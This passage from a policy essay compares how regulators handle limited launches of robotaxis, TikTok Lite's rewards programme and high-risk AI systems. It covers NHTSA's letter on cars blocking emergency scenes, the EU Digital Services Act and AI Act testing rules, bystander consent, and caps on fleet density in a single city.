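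The federal government has no such permit for driving software. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and smoke. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases". A month earlier, a police officer had to move a Waymo car blocking the way to a gas explosion, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

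Morrison promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear companies' solutions, though some headlines said he had given them until then to fix the problem. He named no penalty, and Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) found it unclear what the agency would do to companies that fell short. NHTSA can investigate and order recalls, but recalls work best for a defect that engineers can identify in each car and are harder to apply to a shortage of remote staff.

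The agency was also loosening other rules. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* listed plans to revise standards for parts such as windscreen wipers and mirrors, so that companies would need fewer exemptions for cars without human controls. The agency had also begun work on its first performance standards for automated driving, which could eventually give it a test for companies to pass.

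### TikTok Lite in France and Spain

*Regulating Robotaxis* uses a 2022 United Nations resolution on road safety to show how American and European regulators differ. Both sides supported a sentence about taking scientific evidence into account when new technologies reach the roads. The Americans understood it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, while the Europeans thought it meant that regulation should come before the data.

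The European Union has applied the second approach to large online platforms. Article 34 of its Digital Services Act requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it poses to society, such as harm to children, public health or media pluralism. The company must do this every year and before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

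The launch of TikTok Lite in France and Spain in April 2024 tested this duty. Under the app's rewards programme, adults earned points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. On 17 April, the European Commission demanded the risk assessment within 24 hours. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme because it feared that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children who got past the age checks. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. In August, it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the whole EU and not to launch a similar one there.

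The Commission only had to ask for an assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch. It didn't have to show that anyone in France or Spain had become addicted. Under this law, a company can't use a two-country launch as a substitute for considering the risks beforehand. The drawback is that nobody learned how harmful the rewards were.

The law would probably also have required Facebook to assess its Explore Feed test before running it in Slovakia, since the change affected people's access to news. It would not have covered the test in Bolivia or Cambodia.

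The law's threshold does not account for local density. If everyone in Estonia used a small company's app that was unavailable elsewhere, the app would have about 1.4 million users. That is far too few for the duty to apply, even if the app had replaced every other way people there got their news.

### Real-world tests under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has separate rules for what it calls testing in real-world conditions. They let companies try out certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses who can get a loan, before putting them on the market. A national authority must approve the company's plan, though in most cases 30 days without a reply count as approval. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

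People who take part must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The consent requirement does not apply to some police uses, where asking people would defeat the purpose of the test.

These protections cover few of the launches discussed so far. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval laws, and a general chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that opens a chatbot to everyone in Ireland has put it on the market, so the law treats this as a release, not a test. Even where the testing rules apply, they protect participants better than bystanders. For example, a job seeker who never used the experimental software, but lost a place to someone it favoured, would have had no chance to refuse.

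### People who never agreed to a test

Cyclists who share the road with a robotaxi haven't chosen to be exposed to it, as its passengers have. The Assembly's paper cites a survey in which 72.5 per cent of San Francisco's robotaxi riders trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51 per cent of pedestrians and cyclists and 47 per cent of other drivers. People in small countries have a similar complaint. During Facebook's Explore Feed test, the Serbian journalist Stevan Dojčinović wrote a New York Times article with a headline addressed to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder: "My Democracy Isn't Your Laboratory".

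The usual reply is that somebody has to be first, that a limited launch harms fewer people, and that a wide release doesn't ask for users' consent either. If a product harms one user in 10,000, a launch to five million people harms about 500, while a release to 100 million harms about 10,000.

This argument is convincing only if the company finds the fault and fixes it before widening the launch. Otherwise the wider launch exposes more people to the harm the test population has already suffered. The argument is weakest when a limited launch is unlikely to detect the harm, such as one that develops slowly, or when the company measures only whether users like the product. A company that makes this argument should say beforehand what it will measure and what would make it stop, and should publish the results for the people who bore the risk.

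The reply also leaves open who goes first. New Zealanders have been first many times because they are few, far away and speak English. A company could give every community the same chance of being picked by choosing its test areas at random, as Allcott recommends for statistical reasons. A percentage rollout shares the risk even more evenly, but a company that wants to find a density-dependent harm early has to concentrate the risk in a few places. The consent of the people who live there then becomes more important.

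Elected local officials could decide on behalf of pedestrians, since asking every pedestrian isn't practical. California gives these officials little say. A robotaxi company must notify a city in writing of the roads it will use, the start date and the operating hours, but not the number of cars. The city has no veto.

### Which of these rules count the cars in one place?

Most of the rules respond to a product's location, its features or its past failures:

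| Rule | What triggers a review or limit | Role of local density |
|---|---|---|
| California's deployment permit | New area, road type, vehicle or hours | None before growth; the DMV can cut a fleet afterwards |
| SFCTA's proposal | Move to the next stage | Limits each operator's cars per resident |
| China's 2026 pause | A major failure | None; it stopped expansion everywhere |
| Digital Services Act | New feature on a very large platform | None; it counts users across the EU |
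| AI Act testing rules | Test of a high-risk system | No set limit |

Only SFCTA's proposal limits density in advance. A ride-hailing driver at the January conference suggested capping driverless cars at 5 per cent of California's ride-hailing vehicles. Because that cap would apply statewide, companies could still put most of those cars in San Francisco.

California could close much of the gap by adding a doubling of the fleet in any city to the DMV's list of changes that need approval. A company that grew from 100 cars to 1,600 would then face four reviews. At each one, it could simulate a blackout at the next fleet size and show how long its cars and the emergency services would wait for an answer. In the example with twenty remote staff, a company with 400 cars would have found the ten-minute wait before it put the other 400 on the road.
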